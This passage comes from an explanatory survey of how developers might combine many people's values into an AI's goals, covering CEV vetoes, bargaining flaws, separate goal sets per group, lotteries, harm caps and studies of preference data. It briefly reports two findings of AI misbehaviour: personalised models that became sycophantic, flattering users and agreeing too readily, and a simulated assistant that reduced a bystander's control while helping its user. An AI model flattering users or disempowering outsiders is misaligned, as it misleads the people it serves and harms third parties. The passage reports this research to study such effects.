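The judge might also reject a good outcome. Yudkowsky expects any much better future to contain something that would horrify people today, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. Repeated vetoes would also let the programmers steer the outcome. If they can try three procedures and keep the one they like, they have about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, the information needed to pick one option out of three. Sixteen procedures would give them 4 bits. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries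 and regards a search through sixteen as a sign of incompetence.

Arbital describes a more elaborate check, intended for a case in which 90 per cent of humanity would, even after extrapolation, happily own artificial people as slaves:

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would coherently want.
2. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, who can accept or reject that result but not edit it.
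3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
4. If the contributors reject the second result as well, the AI shuts down.

The standard here is what the people who built the AI would find acceptable. Arbital gives more weight to those who contributed more, which could be measured by what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much they did out of all they could have done. The contributors can defend their veto by saying that nobody has to run a machine they would regret building. That justifies stopping, but it doesn't show that everyone else would find the same futures tolerable.

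### People who lose by the choice

Even when every endpoint is good overall, people can have reason to object to the one they get. Suppose one endpoint gives group 1 a benefit of 90 and group 2 a benefit of 60, another reverses these figures, and everyone regards 50 as acceptable. An arbitrary detail in the starting procedure could then leave either group with 30 less than it might have had. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has a special right to choose the details, and jokes that he would roll thirteen dice to set the program's random numbers and then auction the dice. A lottery would be fair here, because both groups would have an equal chance of their better result and neither would fall below the acceptable level.

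The lottery is harder to defend if the standard applies only to the average. Benefits of 80 and 20 also average 50, but they leave one group far below the level everyone thinks acceptable. So the losers can reasonably accept their loss only if the standard applies to each group or each person separately.

People may also disagree about who should be in the lottery. Arbital includes everyone now alive because this is a simple boundary that people could settle on without long negotiations. A comment on the page lists rival proposals: equal weight for every creature an AI could extrapolate, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, weight according to present influence, or weight for future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights may not prevent a fight, because they would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation a project needs.

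Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows that a procedure can look fair and still give great power to people who want to harm others. He examines the version of CEV that Arbital described in 2016, which uses a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on which successor AI to build. They have to bargain as if one randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome.

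Suppose that 1 per cent of people are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. For everyone else, a good future is worth 1, no future is worth 0, and the fanatics' favourite outcome is worth −100. Without a deal, everyone else expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Their delegates would therefore rather give the fanatics all the world's resources, as long as the fanatics did no harm with them. If the fanatics' favourite outcome is worth −1,000 instead, everyone else expects about −9 without a deal. Their delegates would then accept a future worth −8, in which the fanatics inflict a milder punishment on everybody.

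In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was enough reason not to use the random choice of a dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, perhaps including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. The flaw had been public for about seven years, which counts against the hope that designers can easily recognise a satisfactory starting point.

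Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a preference about a particular person unless it shows concern for that person's wellbeing or the person approves of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer use the threat of punishment to extract concessions. The proposal needs a careful definition of concern, because a fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment will save the victim's soul. Cederborg concludes more broadly that no AI that simply does what a group wants can be safe for the group's members, since each person has almost no control over how the group's preferences about them affect the AI. His example shows this for one bargaining rule, but under other rules the danger depends on how many people want to harm others and how much power the rule gives them.

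### Starting points that do not correct themselves

Self-rewriting would not have fixed this flaw, because the delegates vote on the successor AI, so the fanatics' threat would affect the new procedure as well as the old one. Rewriting removes only the errors that people with influence under the current procedure would want removed.

Yudkowsky describes a similar danger under majority rule. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20 per cent. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to write a list of rights into the starting procedure to prevent it. He thinks that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expects people to add a bill of rights themselves when they rewrite the procedure. Until the AI is irrevocably running, the programmers or a Last Judge could still switch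 it off.

Designers can also prefer starting points that keep other possibilities open. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued against permanently locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see. Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning to defend starting with a collective procedure instead of one that gives every individual their own wish. He argues that people could use a collective procedure to move to an individual one, but people acting separately would have no way to redesign the rules that governed them all. However, a collective procedure also allows a majority to exclude a minority, who would then have no vote to reverse the decision.

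## The view that different groups should have different goal sets

When everyone shares one AI, any group that loses the choice of goals has to live with the result. Developers could avoid many of these losses by giving each group an AI with its own goal set. Supporters of this idea make three claims, each of which needs its own argument:

- Different groups that use the same procedure get different goal sets.
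- Each goal set is acceptable to the group it came from.
- Each group is entitled to have its AI act on its own goal set.

Suppose two towns each vote on whether the chatbot in their schools should answer pupils' questions about sex, and 70 per cent vote yes in one town and no in the other. If a result is acceptable only when four in five residents can live with it, and the losing 30 per cent cannot, neither town's result is acceptable. Even a unanimous vote of the adults would not show that a town was entitled to its choice, because the pupils had no vote and might be worse off without the answers.

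### When acceptable goal sets overlap

Suppose goal sets differ only in how often a chatbot warns users about risky choices, from 0 (never) to 10 (always), and two groups each accept a range of settings.

| Ranges | Group 1 accepts | Group 2 accepts | Both accept | What is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 6 | One shared chatbot, with some room for error |
| Touching | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 | Only 5 | One shared chatbot, with no room for error |
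| Disjoint | 0 to 4 | 6 to 10 | Nothing | Separate chatbots, or a shared one that fails at least one group |

If the ranges don't overlap, no choice of weights can produce a shared setting that both groups accept. Separate chatbots can also be worthwhile when the ranges do overlap. For example, if group 1 likes 2 best and group 2 likes 8 best, a shared setting of 5 is acceptable to both but three points from each group's favorite.

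The ranges depend on how strict each group's standard is. In the disjoint case, both groups would accept 5 if each tolerated one more point. Groups also have a reason to exaggerate their strictness. In the overlapping case, group 1 could claim it accepts nothing above 4, which would leave 4 as the only shared setting.

With three or more groups, every pair may have a goal set they both accept even though no goal set is acceptable to every group. If one group accepts goal sets A and B, another accepts B and C, and a third accepts A and C, any two groups could share an AI, but all three could not.

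### Norms for an AI's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues defend the contractualist view that an AI should follow standards people could agree on despite their different values. They point out that annotators who rate an answer as helpful or harmless are judging how well the chatbot does a job, not what they want overall. They conclude that the standards should come from the AI's social role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while a general assistant should admit when it is unsure what its user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and refuse to harm others.

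Zhi-Xuan and colleagues oppose building a single AI to maximise everyone's combined preferences. They argue that people have no agreed scale for comparing their benefits, and that the calculation would be harder than the one central economic planners failed at. They add that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial AI, and that whoever controlled it would have immense power. They would rather have many AIs, each following norms negotiated by the people it affects. If groups cannot agree about an AI that hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own and lose only the benefits of cooperating.

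This is a good argument for having many goal sets, but not necessarily for having one for each group. Two groups with different values might still agree on one set of norms for a tax adviser and another for a comedy writer. Justifying a goal set for each group would also require showing that groups disagree about what it means to do the same job well.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) offer an argument for this view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They think that people mostly follow a sense of what is appropriate in their community, and that this sense is full of local detail. People feel a breach of a local rule as strongly as a breach of one that all cultures share. The only principles that could please everyone are therefore general ones that leave out this detail. An AI built on them would be a "lowest common denominator"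 model, designed for too many audiences and satisfying none. They add that every decision about a shared AI creates winners and losers, and that a society has to keep the losers engaged.

They imagine a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing, that run on the same model. Someone who opens the comedy app accepts its norms and cannot reasonably complain about a rude joke. This argument depends on the user having chosen the app, so it does not apply to a pupil whose school provides only one chatbot.

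Communities also contain people who disagree, so each community needs its own weights and thresholds. Members who lose can sometimes leave, as some users of large social networks have done. But Leibo and colleagues note that many users stay on platforms they disagree with because they would lose their audience or income if they left.

### Personalised and steerable models

Developers can avoid disagreement inside groups by making each group a single person. A personalised model adapts to its user, while a steerable model follows whatever perspective or group it is told to represent. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a steerable model given a demographic label may change its answers but base them on stereotypes, so developers have to compare its answers with those of real members of the group. This comparison becomes harder as groups get smaller. Dividing 1,000 respondents by five age bands, two genders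 and five religions leaves an average of only 20 people in each group.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much people gain from personalised training. In an earlier study, 1,500 people had given an average of about 46 ratings each to chatbot answers. Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to train two versions of a small language model. One learned from everyone's ratings pooled, while the other also learned a short numerical code for each person. Two years after the earlier study, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to one given a written description of them.

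| Model | Chosen as best after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse population's ratings. Adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points, and the two trained models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after a full conversation. The advantage of the trained models was similar whether people discussed their values, a controversy or anything they liked.

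Both trained models were also more sycophantic (they flattered users and agreed too readily), and participants tended to reward this. A person may therefore like a goal set in a short conversation but reject it after seeing its long-term effects.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that people need separate models for ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence about deep moral disagreements, because a person's 46 ratings may reflect their taste in answers more than their values. The pooled model could also adapt to people indirectly, because their questions revealed something about them.

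Participants still cared about personalisation. The share who asked for personalised guidance when describing how they wanted AI to behave rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2025. They preferred methods that relied on ratings and stated preferences to methods that inferred their preferences from information such as their psychological traits.

### Effects on outsiders

An AI that serves one person or group well can make life worse for others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals. The paper measured a person's control by how much their actions determine what happens next. For example, a bystander who is equally likely to try moving in any of four directions has 2 bits of control if all four squares are free, 1.5 bits if boxes block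 two of them, and zero if boxes block all four.

The assistant learned to increase the user's control and ignored the bystander's. The bystander had less control than with a baseline assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and exact objective. These figures come from artificial grids, so they don't measure how often real assistants do this. An assistant can cause the problem without a hostile goal. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet.

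A designer could protect the bystander by adding the bystander's control, multiplied by a number λ, to what the assistant maximises. Yang and colleagues mention this kind of objective but did not test it. If moving a box gives the user 1 bit of control and reduces the bystander's control by 2 bits, the assistant moves it only when λ is below one half. Somebody has to choose λ, which sets how much weight outsiders get.

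Some effects arise only when many people use such systems. *Position* (2026) argues that AIs optimised for each user's satisfaction may increase polarisation and erode people's shared understanding of facts, even if every user is pleased with the answers.

Outsiders may also object to an AI that does nothing to them. Leibo and colleagues expect some people to be outraged that apps with other norms exist. If designers count this outrage as harm, hardly any group can have unusual goals, but excluding it means giving it a weight of zero.

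Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that when people have preferences about each other's private choices, even a modest right to choose can conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose that only one of two groups can have an uncensored chatbot. The strict group would prefer that nobody have it, but would rather use it itself than let the permissive group use it. The permissive group thinks the strict group would benefit most from it, but would rather use it itself than see it go unused. If each group decides about its own use, the strict group will choose not to use the chatbot and the permissive group will choose to use it. Yet both groups would prefer that the strict group use it instead. No outcome respects both groups' choices and their shared preference, so groups must sometimes give up either their right to choose or a change that they both want.

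### Shared decisions and outer limits

Some decisions cannot differ between groups. Everyone on a road has to drive on the same side, and a power grid cannot follow two incompatible plans for a blackout. A single AI that controlled most of the world's resources would turn nearly every decision into a shared one. Zhi-Xuan et al. and Leibo et al. want to prevent any one system or group from gaining that much power. That may be wise, but it leaves open what goals such an AI should have if somebody builds one.

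Supporters of separate goal sets usually accept limits on what groups may choose. Leibo and colleagues describe several levels of control, each of which would leave some choices to the level below. Users could adjust their own AIs, communities and app developers could set norms for an app, companies could set rules for the underlying model, and governments could regulate all of them.

The limits on each group's goals also depend on weights and thresholds. Suppose a community of 1,000 people wants an AI that would give each member a benefit of 8 but do 0.5 of harm to each of 10,000 outsiders. The total benefit is 8,000 and the total harm is 5,000, so a rule that weights everyone equally permits the AI. A rule that gives outsiders double weight forbids it. A rule that forbids only harms above 1 per person permits it, however many outsiders there are.

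The communities also need a rule for adopting limits. If every community must agree, a community whose AI causes harm can block any limit. If a simple majority is enough, a majority can ban harmless goals it dislikes.

Even so, groups may find it easier to agree on outer limits than on a complete goal set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can more easily agree on norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Two communities may disagree about what makes a good life but both want to stop AIs from helping people poison a reservoir.

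### Drawing lots for a shared AI

Groups that have to share an AI can use a lottery instead of combining their values. In a *random dictatorship*, the designer picks one person or group at random, and the AI does what that person or group considers ideal. The designer can draw once for the whole system or separately for each decision. Either way, nobody has to compare one group's benefits with another's.

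Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if everyone wants the same behaviour, this method always leads the AI to adopt it. They also show that people cannot gain by lying about what they want, because their answer matters only if the lottery picks them, and an honest answer then gives them their ideal. This holds for any chances of being picked that the designer fixes before seeing the answers, though these chances are themselves weights.

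The lottery also doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose an AI can handle a type of request in one of two ways, and we measure benefits against an AI that picks between them at random.

| Method | Each of 90 people | Each of 10 people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −10 | −10 |
| B | −1 | +10 | +10 |

If everyone has an equal chance, the lottery picks A nine times out of ten, and the total averages −8. Tossing a coin would average zero, and choosing B would give 10. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no general limit. Suppose the total gives weight to more than one person and the AI's behaviour can vary in at least two ways. Then, whatever the lottery's chances and however small a fraction one picks, some preferences leave the lottery with less than that fraction of the best available total. The bad cases resemble this example, with a few people who care intensely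 and a large majority who mildly want the opposite.

This pattern did not generally arise in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, runaway trolleys and chatbot answers. In those datasets, the lottery lost only a limited share of the best total. The theorem shows that designers need to check people's preferences before relying on the lottery, not that the lottery usually works badly.

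Developers may need new data to run such a lottery. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that comparisons between pairs of answers do not reveal what share of people put each answer first. If half of a population ranks three answers ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, every head-to-head vote is a tie, and the lottery should pick A or C. If all six rankings are equally common, every vote is again a tie, but the lottery should pick each answer a third of the time. Developers could tell the two populations apart by asking people for their first choice.

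Separate draws can also produce conflicting decisions. If each car's side of the road were chosen by lot at every junction, cars would soon crash. A single draw avoids this, but if a very powerful AI used one, it could let the fanatics in Cederborg's example decide everyone's future.

### Capping the harm to any group

Designers can instead maximise the total benefit while limiting how much anyone may lose. In the example of methods A and B, suppose nobody may lose more than 0.5 on average. The AI must then use A a quarter of the time and B the rest. Each of the 90 people loses 0.5, each of the other ten gains 5, and the total benefit is 5. If nobody may lose anything, the AI must use A and B equally often, and the total benefit is zero.

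Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several caps. One requires that nobody be worse off than under an AI that chooses at random, and another that nobody be worse off than under the lottery. An AI can always meet the first by choosing at random and the second by running the lottery. A third cap limits each person's loss to a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained.

They calculated the effects of such caps using 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. Standard RLHF, the lottery and maximising the total all left some people worse off than an AI that chose at random. The caps kept everyone's losses within the chosen limit, but stricter caps lowered the average benefit. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

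The same method can cap the loss to a group, but a cap on the group's average loss may still allow a large loss to one member. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the lottery's chances and the caps gains power, but they leave open who that should be.

### Moral relativism and pluralism

Someone can support letting groups choose different goals without accepting moral relativism, the view that moral judgments are true only relative to a culture or group. Even if there is a single moral truth, the right rule for an AI that manages water may be different in a desert and a rainforest. People may also have a right to run their own lives, even if they make mistakes. Leibo and colleagues suggest that communities can experiment with different norms in parallel, so that failures stay local and others can copy what works.

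Relativism does not show that groups are entitled to their own goals, because the claim that all groups have this entitlement is itself a moral claim about everyone. If a group's morality requires it to impose its values on its neighbours, a relativist cannot object on grounds that hold for every group.

Value pluralism is a different view, which holds that there are several genuine values, such as liberty and equality, and that no single ranking of them is always correct. This would explain how two conflicting goal sets could both be good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they argue that people cannot always compare their options on one scale. But groups could also want separate AIs because they have different tastes, or because one ranking is correct but they cannot agree which. Pluralism also does not determine which groups should get to choose.

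Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, come closer to relativism. They think even the standards for what counts as a fact are products of culture, and they do not assume that ideal reasoning would bring people to agree. But they deny that "anything goes". They think people can defend a ban on war crimes as a practical rule that lets different groups live together, without treating it as a timeless truth. In their 2024 paper, they also acknowledge that societies have considered slavery appropriate, so a community's approval is not enough to make a goal set good.

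A group that rejects the outer limits may ask why it should obey them. In the 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues answer that rules can hold a society together without everyone's agreement, because people may comply out of respect for the process, self-interest, or fear of punishment. This explains why a group might obey but doesn't show that it should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. That offers dissenters a reason to obey, but it requires a judgment about what is reasonable that applies to every group.

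## How much the outcome moves when real preferences are used

Most of the examples so far use numbers invented to make the result change. Real preferences may be less finely balanced. If changing the weights and thresholds hardly moves the result, somebody still has to choose them, as Baum says, but the choice matters little. If the result moves a lot, developers need good reasons for their settings, and it becomes harder to argue that any of several outcomes is good enough. Researchers have tested this by applying different rules to the same people's preferences. Their findings range from no detectable difference to the loss of two-fifths of the benefit people could have had.

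### Five ways to combine the same ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five short exchanges with a chatbot and rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the exchanges concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filters, so some were offensive. About three people rated each of the 1,761 exchanges. Their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases, counting even the small gap between "agree" and "strongly agree".

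The researchers then trained seven small open models on the toxicity ratings, using five rules for combining the ratings. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the score fell compared with the same models before this training.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
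| The most common rating for each answer (majority vote) | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority votes and unanimity rules discard.

But the rules also produced different amounts of training data. Keeping everything gave the models 5,475 toxicity ratings, while a majority vote left one for each of the 1,761 exchanges. If raters disagreed about toxicity as often as they did overall, the unanimity rule left only about 260, so its poor result may be due largely to a shortage of data. The amount of data cannot explain most of the gap between majority vote and keeping every rating, because averaging also left one rating per exchange and did almost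 as well as keeping them all.

A likelier explanation is that three raters are too few for a meaningful majority vote on a five-point scale. If they choose "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", the vote is tied, and the researchers broke ties at random. The "majority" rating is then one person's rating, which would explain why majority vote did hardly better than a single rater. An average uses all three ratings. If this explanation is right, much of the gain from averaging comes from cancelling out individual errors, and a majority vote among a hundred raters might do much better. The experiment is good evidence that the combining rule matters when there are few raters, but weaker evidence that majority voting harms safety by silencing minorities.

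The rating scale made a smaller difference. Toxicity fell by 0.225 when the researchers merged the five points into three, and by 0.198 when they dropped the neutral ratings and kept only "agree" and "disagree". The full scale did about 22 per cent better than the two-point one, though dropping the neutral ratings again meant less data.

For the comparisons between groups, the researchers did equalise the number of ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. The scales run from 0 to 1, so these differences are 3 to 5 percentage points. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was about 8 points.

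The groups had a modest effect partly because their members disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups. The gaps between groups of raters were also smaller than the reported percentages suggest. The paper reports that men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, but this figure refers to odds. If a woman had a 50 per cent chance of giving an answer at least a certain toxicity rating, a man's chance would have been about 45 per cent.

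All these results depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores, which agreed with human experts' judgments 85 per cent of the time in a check of 50 answers. The scores measure every model against one standard of toxicity, so they cannot show whether women preferred the models trained on women's ratings, or whether men found those models worse.

The balance between two values in the training data and the choice of training algorithm each mattered at least as much as the rule for combining people's ratings. When the researchers added the emotional awareness ratings to the toxicity ratings, toxicity fell by 0.159 instead of 0.243, while emotional awareness hardly changed. This had about the same effect as switching from every rating to majority vote. The training algorithm had a larger effect. The main experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse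 answers. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives each answer a numerical reward, toxicity fell by only 0.020 on the same mixed data.

### Kidneys, chatbots, food and trolleys

A change in a toxicity score does not show how much people gain or lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this from real choices in the four datasets mentioned earlier. In the first, people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, people from five countries compared chatbot answers. In the third, 19 people connected with a food charity each made 45 choices about who should receive donations. The fourth came from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide which of two groups to save in a version of the trolley problem.

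The researchers calculated the highest total benefit an AI could provide over choosing at random if it weighted everyone equally. They then calculated how much of that benefit people would lose if the AI instead followed one randomly drawn person, as in the random dictatorship described earlier.

| Decision | Share of benefit lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
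| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83 to 17, and a margin of 0.41 to a split of roughly 70 to 30.

The lottery loses more when margins are small because it sometimes picks someone who wants the worse option. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer the option with the higher total benefit. The lottery chooses that option nine times out of ten and the other one once, so it captures 0.9 − 0.1 = 80 per cent of the possible gain over choosing at random. If the split is 60 to 40, it captures only 20 per cent. Across many questions, it follows from the definitions in the paper that

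share of benefit lost = 1 − (sum of stake × margin) / (sum of stakes)

A question's stake is the total benefit that depends on it, and the margin is negative if most people prefer the worse option. If every question had the same stake, a margin of 0.66 would mean a loss of at least 34 per cent. The actual loss in the kidney dataset was less than half that, which suggests that people agreed more on the questions where more was at stake. The other three datasets show the same pattern.

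The formula also explains why people lose more when they disagree about direction than when they disagree about strength. If everyone prefers the same option but some people care ten times as much, the lottery always picks that option and nobody loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people mostly agreed about which features should count in a patient's or a charity's favour, and disagreed about how much. With trolley problems and chatbot answers, people often wanted opposite things.

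This fits the smallest and largest losses in the table, but the loss was larger for food donations than for chatbot answers. People can agree on the direction of every feature and still make opposite choices. Suppose two people want food to go to poor recipients who live nearby, but one cares twice as much about poverty as about distance and the other the reverse. If one recipient is poorer and the other is nearer by a similar amount, the two people will choose different recipients. With only 19 participants, a few people's priorities could also have affected the result.

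The figure for trolley problems may be too high. The researchers checked how well their estimates of each person's preferences predicted choices they had held back. The estimates were right about 88 per cent of the time for kidneys, 80 per cent for food and 75 per cent for chatbot answers, but only 60 per cent for trolley problems, where guessing would be right half the time. Errors in the estimates can look like disagreement between people, which makes the margins seem smaller and the losses larger. People are also somewhat inconsistent, and participants in the kidney survey changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time when a question was repeated.

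These losses matter even to developers who would never use a lottery, because standard RLHF has the same average effect as one. If annotators chose consistently and supplied equal shares of the labels on every kind of question, a developer who pooled everyone's labels on chatbot answers would lose about a quarter of the available benefit. But when people chose consistently, the lottery also spread benefits more evenly than the other rules, so a designer who cares about equality might accept a lower total.

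The researchers also tested how much their results depended on how they modelled preferences. They let the value of a feature level off or rise faster as the feature increased, so that an extra year of life could count for less after the first twenty. If this model was correct, using the simpler one instead would have reduced the total benefit to people by 1 to 4 per cent. In these datasets, the rule for combining preferences therefore mattered far more than the choice between these two models.

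### Changing who takes part

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to chatbots about subjects they chose. The study, run in late 2023, used 21 chatbots. Participants first saw answers from up to four of them and rated each answer on a sliding scale, which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. Some of the same people later took part in PRISM-X, an experiment on personalised training.

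The ranking of the chatbots depended on who rated them and on the subject of the conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower among those in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher among those in Africa. One model did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones.

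But changes in rank can make small differences look large. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models scored almost the same. A model could therefore fall several places because of a slight difference in taste, or by chance.

The researchers then simulated a small group choosing one chatbot for everybody. Some groups were 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from a sample designed to represent the United States. Others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. Larger representative groups tended to choose chatbots that the whole population rated more highly, while groups of men tended to choose worse ones than representative groups did. Compared with representative groups of the same size, groups of white participants chose chatbots that the population as a whole rated more highly but people who were not white rated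 lower, so a designer who looked only at the overall average would have seen an improvement.

No chatbot came close to satisfying everyone. Even the most popular one in the United States had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's first choice among four, although random choice would give 25 per cent. The study's participants all spoke English, its models date from 2023, and the researchers told those models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left little room for differences in values to show.

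Later work has found fairly small effects from training models on different people's ratings. For example, Ali and colleagues found differences of 3 to 5 points, and PRISM-X found a small gain from personalised training.

Another later finding suggests that studies like these may understate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the chatbot comparisons in the previous section, compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries. Ali and colleagues report that the models' answers varied much less than the people's preferences. If the available answers are all similar, changing the weights can make little difference because every rule will produce a similar result.

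### Choosing by the average, the product or the minimum

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) compared three welfare functions in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They put people in the United Kingdom into groups of four or five and asked for short written opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model used these opinions to write 16 possible consensus statements. A second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each statement, and a welfare function combined these predictions into one score per statement. The group then rated the highest-scoring statement on a seven-point scale.

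The researchers found no reliable difference between choosing by the average, the product or the minimum, either in the group's average agreement or in the agreement of its least satisfied member.

The differences may have been small for several reasons. In about half of the rounds, everyone in the group started on the same side. All 16 statements came from a model trained to write good consensus statements, so the best one for the average member was probably acceptable to the others too. The researchers had also removed questions likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, according to the paper's appendix, and those are the questions where the choice of welfare function would matter most. Bakker and colleagues say they cannot conclude from these results that different welfare functions lead to different behaviour, but the results do not show that the functions are interchangeable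 either.

Leaving people out affected the result in this experiment, although the choice of formula had no visible effect. The researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling the group. Those members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the others on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

Kim and colleagues also found a small effect in the Indian health programme described earlier, where a single policy scored close to the best possible no matter how much priority the designer gave to the worse off.

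Ding and colleagues tested what happens when a designer gives some people extra weight. Real labels covered a fifth of the comparisons, and an AI model's guesses covered the rest. They scored how accurately these labels represented each person's preferences, out of 100. Then they picked a tenth of the people at random and doubled their weight when deciding which labels to buy.

The favoured tenth received more than a third of the real labels, and their average score rose by 9 to 10 points. The overall average and the scores of the worst-served people both fell. When the researchers also gave strong priority to the people with the lowest scores, the favoured group still scored about 4 points higher than under equal weights, even though the overall average was only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower.

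Most of this difference disappeared after training. The researchers trained models on data produced by four different settings and tested them on new comparisons for the same people. No measure differed by more than 0.13 points between the settings. By comparison, choosing labels with their method instead of at random improved each measure by at least 0.37 points.

One reason is that replacing a guess with a real label removes an error from the first score, so a group with more real labels automatically scores higher. The trained model, however, has to predict people's preferences on comparisons it has not seen, and it can learn about one person from another person's labels.

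This experiment doesn't show that training removes the effect of weights, because it used them only to decide whose labels were real. Every comparison counted equally in training, whoever it came from. A developer who gave a favoured group double weight during training might see a larger effect. The preferences in the trained models' data were also synthetic, so they may have been more regular than those of real people.

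### When the result stays the same

A result is most secure when people broadly agree. If a share *a* of people support an option, it keeps its weighted majority as long as the designer gives each opponent less than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the weight of each supporter. At the average margin in the kidney data, a split of 83 to 17, each opponent would need almost five times a supporter's weight to change the result. At the average margin in the trolley data, the figure is about 2.4 times. Some questions are closer than these averages, though, and a split of 52 to 48 reverses if each opponent gets 10 per cent more weight than each supporter.

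The result can be stable despite disagreement if there is an option that nobody strongly dislikes. But that option also has to be good. Suppose policy A gives two groups benefits of 10 and 2, policy B gives them 2 and 10, and a compromise gives both the same benefit.

| Benefit of the compromise to each group | Weights on group 1 for which the compromise has the highest total |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
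| 7 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 6 | Only 0.5, where all three policies tie |
| 5 | None |

A compromise worth 8 has the highest weighted total over a wide range of weights. With equal weights, it has the highest sum, product and minimum, so designers with different welfare functions would all choose it. A compromise worth 5 still has the highest product and minimum but never the highest weighted total, so the choice of formula again affects which option is chosen. Good compromises may be common in some settings. In about 41 per cent of the rounds where Bakker and colleagues' participants started on opposite sides, at least one of the model's statements got some agreement from every group member.

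The third condition is that the weights are far from a point where the choice switches. If the compromise is worth 7, the nearest switching point is 0.625, so moving the weight on group 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 does not change the result. That point is uncertain if the benefits come from a survey. If the compromise could be worth anything from 6.5 to 7.5, the switching point could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.69, so a weight of 0.55 would be safe but 0.6 would not. Before adopting a goal set, designers can find the nearest switching point and compare its distance from their chosen weights with the likely errors in both the weights and the data.

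A chatbot has a different switching point for each kind of question, so designers who check only its average behaviour may miss a few subjects on which people are divided and its answers are close to changing.

### More capable systems and long-term goals

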